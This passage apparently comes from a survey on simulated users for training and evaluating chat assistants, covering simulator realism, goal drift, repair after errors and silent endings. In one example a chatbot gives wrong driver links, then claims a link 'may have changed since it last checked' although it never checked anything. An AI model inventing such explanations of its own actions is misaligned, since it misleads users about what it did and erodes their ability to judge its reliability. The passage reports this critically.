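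They also suggest why prompting a model to play the user might not be enough. A prompted model replies in much the same way each time, so the transitions are almost deterministic. Real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. An assistant trained only with the simulated user never visits most of the states it will encounter with real ones.

In the main test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants, picked the better one and continued from there. Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, which takes 1,024 real conversations and uses language models to check the assistant's next reply against a list of requirements.

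| Simulator used in training | Preferred to the untrained assistant by people | Better than the untrained assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to play a user | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with a real opening message | not tested | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with a random persona | not tested | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 58.1% | 68.4% |

In tests with people, training an assistant with the simplest prompted simulator produced no detectable improvement, while training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest one. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time. On WildBench, the advantage was largest for creative writing and role play. There was no significant difference for mathematics and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on interacting with the user.

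A larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the original assistant on WildBench 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively. Larger prompted simulators gave no significant gain, presumably because a more capable model writes more fluently but not more like a typical user.

Suh and colleagues also repeated the old experiment of testing each assistant on simulators it hadn't trained with. The scores run from 0 to 100.

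| Assistant | Score with the prompted simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the prompted simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

A developer who tested only with the prompted simulator would see no difference between the two trained assistants. Adding a second simulator doesn't guarantee that the scores will match people's preferences. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator scored 12 points more than the untrained one, but people in the writing study had no preference between the two. This may be partly because the language models that score the conversations reward things people don't value.

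Training with a prompted simulator may still help. CollabLLM's assistant, which also learned from a role-playing language model, raised satisfaction in a study with people, but it was larger and had a different reward. Suh and colleagues' human study also covers only writing, and participants chose between single replies, so it measures which assistant people preferred at each turn but not whether they ended up with a better document.

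### Simulators that abandon their goals

In most of these experiments, the simulator has an assigned goal, which plays the role of $\theta$. The scores are computed on the assumption that it pursues that goal throughout. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, found that language models often don't, with failure rates between 10% and 40%. In their example, a simulated customer told to get a refund accepts store credit instead.

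They read about 50 conversations with two small simulators and sorted the failures into five kinds.

| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Confusing or forgetting part of the goal | 33% |
| Contradicting the instructions, for example by inventing a credit card number | 23% |
| Ending too early or never ending | 21% |
| Running out of turns before finishing | 12% |
| Concentrating on one part of the goal and neglecting the rest | 11% |

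The effect on an evaluation depends on how it scores success. If the simulated customer accepts store credit instead of a refund and the evaluation relies on the customer saying it is satisfied, the assistant's score is too high. If an automatic check finds that the refund is missing, the assistant is marked down for the simulator's mistake.

Even when the simulator's mistakes only add failures, they can change how assistants rank. Suppose the simulator stops following its assigned goal with probability 0.05 in each round, and the task then fails. Without these mistakes, one assistant would succeed 80% of the time and need three rounds, and another would succeed 95% of the time but need eight because it asks more questions. Their measured success rates are $0.8\times0.95^3\approx69\%$ and $0.95\times0.95^8\approx63\%$, so the worse assistant ranks higher.

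Mehri and colleagues reduce these failures by splitting the goal into parts and tracking each one. After every round, a language model marks each task as complete, incomplete or attempted, and each preference or rule of behaviour as followed or not. Giving this record to the simulator before it writes its next message raised the share of parts it handled correctly by up to 5.4 percentage points. Training simulators to track the parts themselves raised that share by up to 14.1 points.

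A simulated user that never gives up on its goal isn't necessarily realistic, though, because real customers sometimes accept store credit. It is hard to make a simulated user change its mind for the same reasons as a person, and about as often. Schatzmann and colleagues called the fixed goal "simplistic" in 2006. Their example was a traveller who begins with a vague idea of a cheap flight to Madrid at Christmas, and gives up on a window seat when only aisle seats are left on a much cheaper flight. The models of changing preferences in the previous section can represent this, but someone would have to estimate from real conversations how often it happens.

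### Repair and competing goals

Real conversations also contain behaviour that most of the simulators and formal models leave out. Chatbot errors are one common cause. In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examines 24 WildChat conversations in which users noticed false statements and pursued them over several turns. The title comes from a user who asked for a link to a laptop's driver page and complained after repeatedly receiving wrong links.

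Erdal identifies four ways users respond to a chatbot's errors. They contradict the chatbot, ask it something they already know, suggest an explanation for the error ("did you hallucinate?"), or complain. He searched for conversations with errors, so the thesis can't show how common any of these responses are.

Users who test a chatbot with questions they can already answer are a problem for an assistant that treats every message as evidence about $\theta$, because they don't need the information they ask for. Such testing can be rational. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable, and right 95% of the time, or unreliable, and right 40% of the time. Acting on a right answer is worth 10, acting on a wrong one is worth −10, and looking elsewhere is worth 5. Trusting the chatbot is then worth 9 if it is reliable and −2 if it isn't, an average of 3.5, so without testing it first, the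 user should look elsewhere.

But suppose the user first asks a question whose answer they know, which lowers $U$ by 0.2. The chatbot gets it right with probability 0.675, and trusting it is then worth about 5.7. If it gets the question wrong, the user looks elsewhere. The test question raises the expected $U$ from 5 to

$$0.475\times9-0.2\times2+0.325\times5-0.2=5.3.$$

Here 0.475 is the probability that the chatbot is reliable and passes, and the first 0.2 is the probability that it is unreliable and passes.

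A model can represent this behaviour if its state includes the user's belief about how reliable the chatbot is, as well as the user's goal. The model should also include the chatbot's explanations for its errors, because they can change that belief. In the laptop conversation, the chatbot said that the link may have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked anything. A user who believes this may reasonably try again, while one who knows that the chatbot is inventing links has less reason to.

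A fuller state would also help when a user has several goals at once. Liu and colleagues kept only conversations with at least four turns on a single task, and sometimes cut a conversation off where the user changed the subject. This makes real and simulated conversations easier to compare, but it excludes conversations in which a user plans a trip, asks about a rash and then returns to the trip. Mehri and colleagues' list of goals, each with its own status, is close to the state that a model of these conversations would need.

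The list doesn't include how much each goal is worth. If an assistant finishes two of three tasks before the user leaves, $U$ depends on which two. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in their travel-planning task by assigning the user numerical preferences. The user saw these only as strong or mild likes and dislikes, but the software used them to score each proposed itinerary and showed the user the result. Their formal objective then subtracts a penalty for each message, much as $U$ does. Outside such an experiment, users don't see a score, so the weights have to come from asking people or watching what they choose.

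### Silent endings and missing goals

Adding more of the transcript to the state can help predict when a user will stop writing, but not what stopping implies about $U$, because satisfied and disappointed users may leave identical transcripts.

Suppose 20% of users end with thanks, 10% end with a complaint and 70% just leave. Without further assumptions, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. A better language model can't narrow this range from the same transcripts without outside evidence of how satisfied and disappointed users write. Surveying a random 400 of the silent users would give the share to within about 3.5 percentage points if they all replied. In practice many wouldn't, and those who did might differ from the rest.

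The comparisons with people in this section provide little evidence about how users decide to leave a conversation. Suh and colleagues required participants to continue for at least five turns. Liu and colleagues didn't let their simulators end a conversation before the fourth turn or continue past the tenth. Zerhoudi and colleagues left modeling when users stop to future work. A simulator fine-tuned on logs can learn when conversations tend to end, but not why.

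Conversations without a definite goal raise a deeper problem. If the user's vague goal becomes more specific, like that of the traveller to Madrid, the state can include a $\theta$ that changes. But someone chatting to pass the evening may not want any result beyond the conversation itself. For this person, a long conversation isn't a burden to subtract from the value of the outcome, and there may be no outcome. We could still write $U$ as a function of the whole transcript, but we couldn't estimate it by checking whether the assistant achieved the user's goal.

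Current methods tend to hide such cases by giving every conversation a goal. Both Liu and colleagues and Suh and colleagues use a language model to process a finished conversation and summarise what the user wanted. The simulator then has this goal from its first message, even if the real user formed it only at the end. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the models that score the assistant are also given the summary.

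Judging a new assistant against a summary of an old conversation can let the old assistant's behavior affect the standard. For example, a user might ask for a sonnet, receive three bad ones and settle for a limerick. A summary might well say that the user wanted a limerick. An assistant that wrote a good sonnet at the first attempt would then score lower than one that wrote a limerick, even though the user would have preferred the sonnet.
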